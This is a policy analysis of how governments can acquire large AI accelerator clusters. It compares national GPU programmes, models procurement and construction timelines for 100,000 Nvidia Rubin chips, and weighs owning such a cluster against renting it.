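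The government set aside about 4,560 crore rupees for this, roughly $500 million. At Bernstein's price, that would buy fewer than 60 Vera Rubin racks, or about 4,000 GPUs, so the subsidy has brought in far more GPUs than the budget could have bought. But the 38,000 figure counts chips that companies have offered, some of which were not yet installed at the time, and they are spread over many providers. Sarvam AI, which the government chose to build an Indian foundation model, received 4,096 H100s for six months.

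The UK government paid £225 million for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with 5,448 GH200s at the University of Bristol. The American company HPE built it, and the university runs it. The government announced the machine in 2023, and it entered full service in July 2025. Researchers and start-ups can apply for time on it.

In September 2025, Nvidia announced a much larger figure for Britain, up to 120,000 Blackwells by the end of 2026. Neoclouds such as Nscale and CoreWeave would own most of those chips and rent them to customers including OpenAI and Microsoft. British developers could rent some too, but the government has not bought any for them.

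Japan has combined a public supercomputer with subsidies to companies. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology has run 6,128 H200s in its ABCI 3.0 supercomputer since January 2025 and lets Japanese companies and universities use them. In 2024 the economy ministry also offered five cloud companies up to 72.5 billion yen towards AI computing. SoftBank, which received separate support, said in July 2025 that it had more than 10,000 GPUs, including over 4,000 Blackwells. It uses them for its own language models and sells access to other companies.

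### The US government's share of Amazon's chips

Even the US government plans to use a company's machines. Amazon and Nvidia intend to build data centres with 100,000 GPUs for federal agencies, as part of Amazon's wider expansion, announced in 2026. The GPUs will run on Amazon's secure infrastructure, for classified work at Impact Level 6 and above.

Amazon will presumably buy and operate the GPUs and charge the agencies for using them, but its announcement does not specify who pays. It also gives no chip generation, order or delivery date. If carried out, the plan would give one government about as many GPUs as the example cluster has, but several agencies would share them, and Amazon does not say that the GPUs would work as a single cluster.

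### Announced and delivered chips

In the table, "no count" means that the announcements and reports described above give no number.

| Programme | Announced | Ordered or licensed | Delivered | Open to public or national developers | Date promised and met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | At least 700,000 | None | None | None | Bidding opened July 2026 |
| South Korea, state | 50,000 | 16,480 | At least 10,584 | At least 10,584 | B300s promised for 2026, trial began in October |
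| South Korea, companies | 210,000 | No count | No count | Mostly the companies' own use | Over several years |
| UAE campus | 5 GW, starting with 1 GW | Licence for 35,000 GB300s (G42) | No count | None known | First 200 MW promised for 2026, commissioning began in December |
| Saudi Arabia | Up to 600,000 | Licence for 35,000 GB300s | No count | No count | Over several years |
| India | 10,000 | About 38,000 offered | No count | Up to 38,000 | Offers passed the target by January 2025 |
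| UK, Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 5,448 | 5,448 | 5,448 | Announced 2023, full service July 2025 |
| UK, companies | Up to 120,000 | No count | No count | Paying customers | Promised for the end of 2026 |
| Japan, ABCI 3.0 | 6,128 | 6,128 | 6,128 | 6,128 | In service January 2025 |
| US government | 100,000 | No count | No count | Federal agencies only | No date |

The figures for India and the British and Japanese machines date from 2025, so those countries may have more chips now. They are still far short of 100,000 Rubins, which are equivalent to about 884,000 H100s. South Korea's GPUs from the 2025 budget are equivalent to about 20,000 H100s, a little over 2 percent of that total, and JUPITER is equivalent to nearly 3 percent.

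### What helped some programmes get chips

South Korea offers the best evidence that having a data centre already built gets chips to users sooner. Its 2026 order went to cloud companies that already had data centres, and the first GPUs reached users within eight months. The National AI Computing Center is getting a similar number of chips from the same government, but it needs a new site and will not be complete until 2028. Diplomacy and Korea's importance to Nvidia can't explain the difference, because both projects have those advantages. The heads of foreign technology companies seem to see the problem too, as they asked the Korean government in July to speed up data-centre permits, according to Song (송, 2026), in *삼성·SK, 빅테크와 1375조 반도체 동맹…'AI 3대 프로젝트' 가동(종합)*.

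Having money available at the time of the order also seems important. South Korea, the UK and Japan had approved budgets for the machines they received, whereas the EU is still looking for most of its €30 billion. The Gulf states had money but also had to wait for US licences, which South Korea, Japan, the UK and India did not need for their chips. The Gulf cases therefore show that diplomatic terms can remove a licensing obstacle, but not that they move a buyer ahead of others in Nvidia's queue.

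A private anchor buyer, a company that commits to use much of a site, can make a far larger project possible. OpenAI is the anchor buyer in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE now has buildings for 200 megawatts, more than any of the public machines described above would need. But the anchor's chips are for its own business, so a national developer gets no GPUs from OpenAI's use of the Abu Dhabi site or from Hyundai's 50,000 Blackwells unless the government negotiates a share.

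South Korea's strongest advantage may be its memory industry. At a summit in San Francisco in July 2026, SK agreed to supply $750 billion of memory over five years to Nvidia and other large technology companies. Nvidia also agreed there to give SK Telecom, part of the same group, priority for Vera Rubin systems and support for up to 2 gigawatts of data centres. Song cites the Korean president's office for both agreements. The priority is hard to reconcile with Huang's rule of "first in, first out", but Nvidia has a clear reason to favour a company whose sister firm makes its scarcest part.

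The two deals may have been a trade, given their timing, but nothing in Song's account makes one a condition of the other. SK Telecom is also a large customer, and Nvidia may just have wanted the sale. It is unclear whether the Korean state has gained any advantage, since its 2,016 Rubins are due in the first half of 2027 through an ordinary tender. Few other countries could try such a trade, because the companies that make HBM are all based in South Korea or the United States.

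With so few cases, these explanations are hard to separate. South Korea has money, existing data centres, large private buyers, a memory industry and good relations with Washington, so we can't tell from its success which of them mattered most. The size of the orders may matter more than any of them. Every programme with a confirmed delivery to public users asked for fewer than 25,000 chips at a time, and most bought them before the memory shortage became severe. A government can get several thousand GPUs if it has the money and a building to put them in, but none of these programmes has yet tried to take delivery of 100,000 Rubin GPUs.

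## Options for a government that starts now

Suppose a government decides in January 2027 to obtain 100,000 current-generation accelerators and has no agreement with any vendor. If it chooses Rubins, it needs about $18.5 billion and 390 megawatts, and will probably wait between two and seven years for the whole cluster to run. The building and the government's own procedures account for more of that range than the chips do.

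### A schedule from January 2027

In the early case, parliament has already approved the money, the country needs no US export licence, and the government takes over a site that a private developer has begun to build. In the middle case, the government takes a year to approve the money and choose a supplier, but starts work on a new site after six months. In the late case, the government asks bidders to propose sites, so construction starts only after it has picked a winner.

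| Step | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget approval and choice of supplier | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Contract and purchase order | 2 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| US export licence, after the order | Not needed | 6 months | 12 months |
| Order to first GPUs | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| First GPUs to last | 5 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| Start of site work to first powered hall | 12 months | 30 months | 42 months |
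| First hall to last | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Storage, after the GPU order | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Commissioning of the last racks | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months |

Some of these figures have precedents. South Korea took three months in 2026 to go from publishing a tender to choosing suppliers. According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, the EU announced its gigafactory plan in February 2025 and expected to choose the winners in early 2027. The six-month licence matches G42's experience in Abu Dhabi.

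The construction times are based on *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), which estimates that a large data centre takes 22 months from project approval to its first running chips in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These estimates, described as preliminary in the paper, exclude early land permitting and use the example of a 100-megawatt site, about a quarter of the size needed here. The paper allows another year to fill the building. The early case allows six months, because Abilene received its first chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 by December.

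The delivery times are the least certain because they depend on how much memory Nvidia can get. They are based on Nvidia's output of its newest system rising from 72,000 GPUs a month to 200,000, and on the buyer getting 10, 5 or 2.5 percent of that output. Ten percent would be a very good share for a new customer.

| Milestone | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | June 2027 | May 2028 | July 2029 |
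| Licence granted | Not needed | November 2028 | July 2030 |
| First GPUs available | December 2027 | May 2029 | January 2031 |
| Storage delivered | December 2027 | May 2029 | July 2031 |
| Last GPUs available | May 2028 | March 2030 | September 2032 |
| First hall ready | April 2028 | January 2030 | July 2032 |
| Last hall ready | October 2028 | January 2031 | July 2033 |
| **Whole cluster running** | **November 2028** | **March 2031** | **October 2033** |

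The site and the GPUs can progress at the same time, so the completion date is

*the later of (last GPUs, last hall) + commissioning.*

In all three cases the site is ready last, five to ten months after everything else. The licence and the storage orders can be completed during the wait for GPUs, so they cause no delay unless something goes badly wrong. If the government in the middle case already had a finished building, the cluster could run in May 2030, and that date would depend on the GPUs. Waiting for the GPUs and receiving them would take 22 of the 38 months before the last one arrived.

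Electricity supply causes much of the delay at the site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that large transformers take more than two years, and sometimes five, to arrive in North America, while large gas turbines take two to three years or more. Even so, they estimate that generating power on site cuts the time to first operation in the United States from 30 months to 18. In the middle case, saving a year on construction would bring completion forward by only ten months, because the GPUs would then be the constraint.

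The government should therefore start with the site and give Nvidia a forecast at the same time. The purchase order is less urgent because, in the middle case, the first GPUs would be available eight months before a powered hall was ready, and Nvidia would probably send them to a customer whose site was ready. Ordering in January 2029 instead of May 2028 would cause no delay if the 12-month wait still held.

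### Why public procurement fits this market badly

The EU's gigafactory tender is the best-documented example. EuroHPC JU, which buys supercomputers for the EU and its member states, is running the tender and sets out the rules in its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

The first difficulty is when the money becomes available. For each of the three largest sites, the EU offers €200 million for a first phase, which member states must at least match. Up to €800 million more for expansion depends on the next EU budget. The public buyers pay for computing time over five years, starting when the site opens. Chip and memory suppliers increasingly want money much earlier. A buyer of 100,000 Rubins would need about $2.5 billion before delivery if the vendor asked for a fifth of the racks' price in advance, roughly the share that Micron's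 long-term customers put up.

A parliament can authorise spending over several years, as it does for warships. Without that authority, officials may negotiate a good contract and then be unable to sign it. Finance ministries have good reason to resist prepayment, since the government could lose its money if the supplier fails, but putting the deposit in escrow can reduce that risk.

An open tender also makes it hard to commit quickly. EuroHPC JU published the call on 30 July 2026 with a November deadline. On 5 November, it extended the deadline for the four medium-sized sites to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures, since no site can win without committed funding from its host country. Bidders for all seven sites had to resubmit their tenders through new links. A bidder that wants to reserve GPUs before the award has to risk its own money on a contract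 it may not get.

The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm on access to hardware, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. The letters don't reserve any chips, but they may make the vendors more willing to talk to the call's winners.

Open tenders protect taxpayers from favouritism and let officials compare offers. South Korea's example suggests they can also be quick when the budget is already in place. Removing competition would give a vendor that already has more bargaining power even greater control over the price. A better remedy is to approve the money first, then run one competition for a framework contract under which the government can place several orders.

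EuroHPC JU has found a sensible way to adjust prices within such a contract. For later purchases, 80 percent of the price follows two indexes, one for producer prices and one for the rent of AI chips, while the other 20 percent stays fixed. If producer prices rise by 5 percent and rents fall by 20 percent, the new price is

*0.8 × 1.05 × 0.80 + 0.2 = 87 percent of the old one.*

This lets the price follow the market without a new tender. But the rules also cap the cost per unit of performance at its original level, so a supplier may have no protection if rents rise.

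Chips also become outdated while the process runs. Under Nvidia's current plans, a government that specified Rubin chips in January 2027 and received them in 2029 would be two models behind the newest. EuroHPC JU avoids this by measuring capacity in H100-equivalents and encouraging bidders to use the latest hardware.

But a fixed performance target also becomes outdated. The three largest gigafactories must each reach 100,000 H100-equivalents, 7 percent of what the largest existing site has today. EuroHPC JU counts a Rubin in a Vera Rubin rack as 7.26 H100s, somewhat fewer than Epoch AI does, so each of the three would need about 13,800 Rubins. All seven sites together could meet the minimum with about 83,000 Rubins, which would cost about $15 billion at the cost per GPU used here. The planned €30 billion would therefore cover what the tender requires, but not 100,000 Rubins at each site.

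### The routes compared

The dates in this table are rough estimates based on the schedule above and on what other buyers have obtained. The rents are for GB300s, because there is no reliable long-term price for Rubins yet.

| Route | Possible date | Cost | Control | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct agreement with a vendor | Late 2028 to 2033 | About $18.5 billion | High | A late site |
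| Domestic company buys, state rents | Late 2028 to 2031 | About $3.5 billion a year for five years | Depends on the contract | The company favours its own work |
| Reserved capacity at a hyperscaler | 2027 to 2029, in instalments | $3.5 billion to $5.9 billion a year | Low | The provider or its government cuts access |
| Pooling with other states | 2030 or later | About $1 billion each for 18 states | Shared | Partners disagree or leave |
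| Other vendors' chips, or older ones | Perhaps a year sooner if a site is ready | Varies | High if owned | Software work and more chips to house |
| About 14,000 Rubins | 2027 to 2028 in an existing building | About $2.6 billion | High | Too small for a leading model |
| Site now, chips ordered later | When the site opens | Perhaps lower | High | The shortage continues |

For many governments, the most practical way to get a large cluster is for a domestic company to buy the chips and the government to promise to rent them for five years. The company can negotiate and pay deposits without running a public tender for every part. A government with a good credit rating can also make lenders more willing to finance the company. Nishball and colleagues judged in July that finance had become one of the main obstacles to building large clusters, after data centres in 2025 and chips in early 2026.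 A government's promise to pay is therefore worth more to a neocloud than it was two years ago.

Annual rent also suits a public budget better than a single purchase, although five years of rent cost nearly as much as buying the cluster, and the company still owns the chips at the end. The contract should give the state the right to use the whole cluster at once for a training run, and to take it over if the company fails. The public share can easily shrink, as in South Korea, where suppliers kept many of the country's B300s for their own services.

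A hyperscaler can probably deliver useful capacity soonest, but it or its own government could later cut off access. That risk is acceptable for some kinds of work. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) recommends asking which assets and workloads can go in which countries, and on what conditions. For instance, a developer could train on public text abroad and use a small domestic cluster for medical records.

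Pooling lowers the cost but makes a long training run harder to arrange. Eighteen member states have signed the EU's joint purchasing agreement, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. If 18 states shared 100,000 Rubin accelerators equally, each could have the whole cluster for about 20 days a year. They would do better to train one model together. The EU's rules require the operator to provide a single block of computing for a heavy job only on a "best-efforts basis", which is a weak guarantee for a project that may need months of uninterrupted use.

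Buyers willing to mix chips can use EuroHPC JU's performance index to estimate roughly how many of each they would need. On that index, 100,000 Rubins match about 107,000 of AMD's MI455X chips, 160,000 GB300s or 217,000 of Google's TPU v7. Choosing GB300s over Rubins would therefore mean housing and connecting 60 percent more chips. The index rests on manufacturers' specifications, so a government should test its own software on the chips before relying on the index.

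A smaller cluster avoids much of the queue. In *Blackwell sold out in weeks. Here's what Rubin demand will look like*, the cloud company Civo reports a confirmed allocation of 2,048 Rubins for delivery in early 2027. The post advertises Civo's service, but the claim is plausible because Nvidia makes that many Rubins in less than a day. Getting 14,000 would be harder, but they would need only about 54 megawatts, which an existing data centre is far more likely to have spare.

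A government can reasonably wait to buy chips, but delaying construction is a poor choice. Memory may get cheaper in 2028, and a government whose first hall opens in 2030 has no use for GPUs before then. Delaying the site would push back the whole project. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value, which is more than the owner would lose if electricity prices doubled. A government that does not sell computing time would lose less money, but its researchers would still have to wait an extra year to use the data centre.

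The most sensible plan for a government with no supply agreement is to start work on the site immediately, rent or buy several thousand GPUs for its researchers, and decide on the full order about a year before the first hall opens. By then it will know whether its researchers have kept the first GPUs busy.

### What a state can bargain with

A government with spare electricity and land ready for construction can save developers time. France, for example, has identified four sites near power stations that it says allow "almost immediate grid connection". Such a government could ask a developer for a share of the GPUs in return for a fast connection.

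The figures from Phillips-Robins and colleagues give an idea of how large that share might be. In their model, a year's delay costs 5.5 percent of a data centre's value, while a 5 percent change in revenue alters the value by 8.5 percent. A developer that gained a year could therefore give up

*5 × 5.5 ÷ 8.5 = about 3 percent of its revenue*

and be no worse off. On a 1-gigawatt site with some 256,000 Rubins, that is the rent from about 8,000 GPUs. A country with several years' advantage over its rivals could ask for more, but power alone is unlikely to get it 100,000 GPUs for public use.

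Capital helps a buyer pay deposits, fund construction and pass the vendor's checks on whether it can pay. But the Gulf states still needed American licences, and accepted investment conditions to get them. Money also gives a buyer little leverage over Nvidia during the shortage.

A domestic memory industry gives a government more direct influence over GPU supply, as SK Telecom's priority for Vera Rubin systems suggests. But SK hynix, Samsung and Micron answer to shareholders, and Nvidia is already among their best customers. A government with memory factories in its country could offer land, power and quick permits for new ones, and in return ask the maker to support a domestic GPU order. This might get it an earlier delivery slot. Ordering the makers to withhold memory would hurt the country's own exporters and reduce the supply of GPUs for everyone.

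The Netherlands has a different kind of power because ASML makes the lithography machines that leading chip factories need. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) proposes that a coalition of middle powers, meaning countries with substantial resources but less power than the US or China, threaten to restrict such equipment if Washington blocks the coalition's access to chips. Leicht calls this a "coercion shield" and expects Nvidia to lobby on the coalition's side because it depends on the same equipment, but admits that the plan is highly risky. Few governments would sensibly risk a trade war over one cluster. The threat might deter the US from refusing licences, but it would not increase the supply of HBM.

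A mutually beneficial trade looks more realistic. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) advises countries to develop one or two specialised strengths and exchange them for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or computing. The existing US-led Pax Silica initiative on AI supply chains could host such bargains. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes that Japan, South Korea and the EU are among the initiative's 24 signatories, but argues that middle powers default to a framework convened in Washington because they have not built their own. They could negotiate as a group within Pax Silica, though France initially opposed the EU's membership.

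### Whether a state should own such a cluster

Leicht makes the most forceful argument for ownership. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force the shutdown of Fable 5, then the leading AI model, for domestic cybersecurity reasons, and allied countries lost access as a side effect. Leicht argues that if the best models become essential to a country's economy and defence, and Washington can withdraw them at short notice, the country needs a leading model of its own.

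Hosting the chips has advantages even if a foreign company runs them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a government can tax, inspect and regulate a data centre on its own territory, and that a government that depends on foreign computing may lose access to it in a crisis. There is also an industrial argument, because a country that never trains large models will probably never become good at it. Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage* notes that South Korea built the steelmaker POSCO despite having no apparent advantage in steel, and that the World Bank later called it the world's most efficient producer. One weakness of the comparison is that a steelworks stays useful for decades, while a cluster lasts about six years.

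Leicht's argument is a poor justification for buying 100,000 Rubins because it concerns a far larger programme. Leicht estimates that a serious attempt to reach the frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years, including $275 billion to $300 billion for 3 million Blackwell-class chips and their data centres. Staff would cost another $65 billion, and keeping the support of voters and affected industries would cost $80 billion. On EuroHPC JU's index, 100,000 Rubins equal about 5 percent of those chips. Leicht doubts that governments will ever spend so much and argues that anything less would fail to provide independence.

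Leicht is especially critical of "fast-followers", developers that stay a few months behind the leaders. Leicht argues that a country can import better models unless the US withholds them, in which case a second-best model won't protect it. This argument leaves out temporary or partial interruptions, which seem at least as likely as a permanent ban. A somewhat weaker model running on domestic chips could keep hospitals and ministries working through several months without access to an American one. That is a good reason for a state to own some accelerators, though it may need far fewer than 100,000 for this.

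Opponents of ownership question what governments would do with the machines. In the essay *Datacenter Delusions*, Leicht doubts that many of the countries buying large amounts of computing know how they will use it. South Korea's half-idle GPUs lend this some support. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* urges leaders to secure access to the best systems rather than try to own every model and data centre.

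A national cluster would also leave a country dependent on American suppliers. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* argues that replacing an American cloud with a domestic data centre moves the dependence from the cloud to the chips, which are still American. This reduces the immediate danger, because installed chips are harder to withdraw than a cloud service. But the owner would need Washington's approval again, directly or indirectly, to replace the chips when they wore out. Jensen Huang has told governments since 2024 that every country must own the production of its intelligence, and Tech Policy Press' *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* notes that his company sells most of the chips this would require.

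Countries that specialise can adapt existing models instead of training their own from scratch. CNAS finds that most national model projects do this by training open models further on local languages and data. RCR Wireless' *Sovereign AI strategies are converging on bottleneck blueprints* argues that most of the economic value will come from running trained models, where cost, speed and legal control over data matter more than the size of a training cluster. A country can start with a few thousand GPUs and add more as use grows, so it loses much less if its forecast is wrong.

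For most governments, the case for renting and specialising is stronger. A cluster of 100,000 Rubins is too small for Leicht's purpose and much larger than a ministry needs to run open models. Owning a cluster that size makes most sense for a state that already has a capable development team, enough confidential or commercial work to fill the machines, and money to replace them after about six years. A state without those could still prepare a site with power. If its plans changed, the site would keep its value because a private developer would want it.
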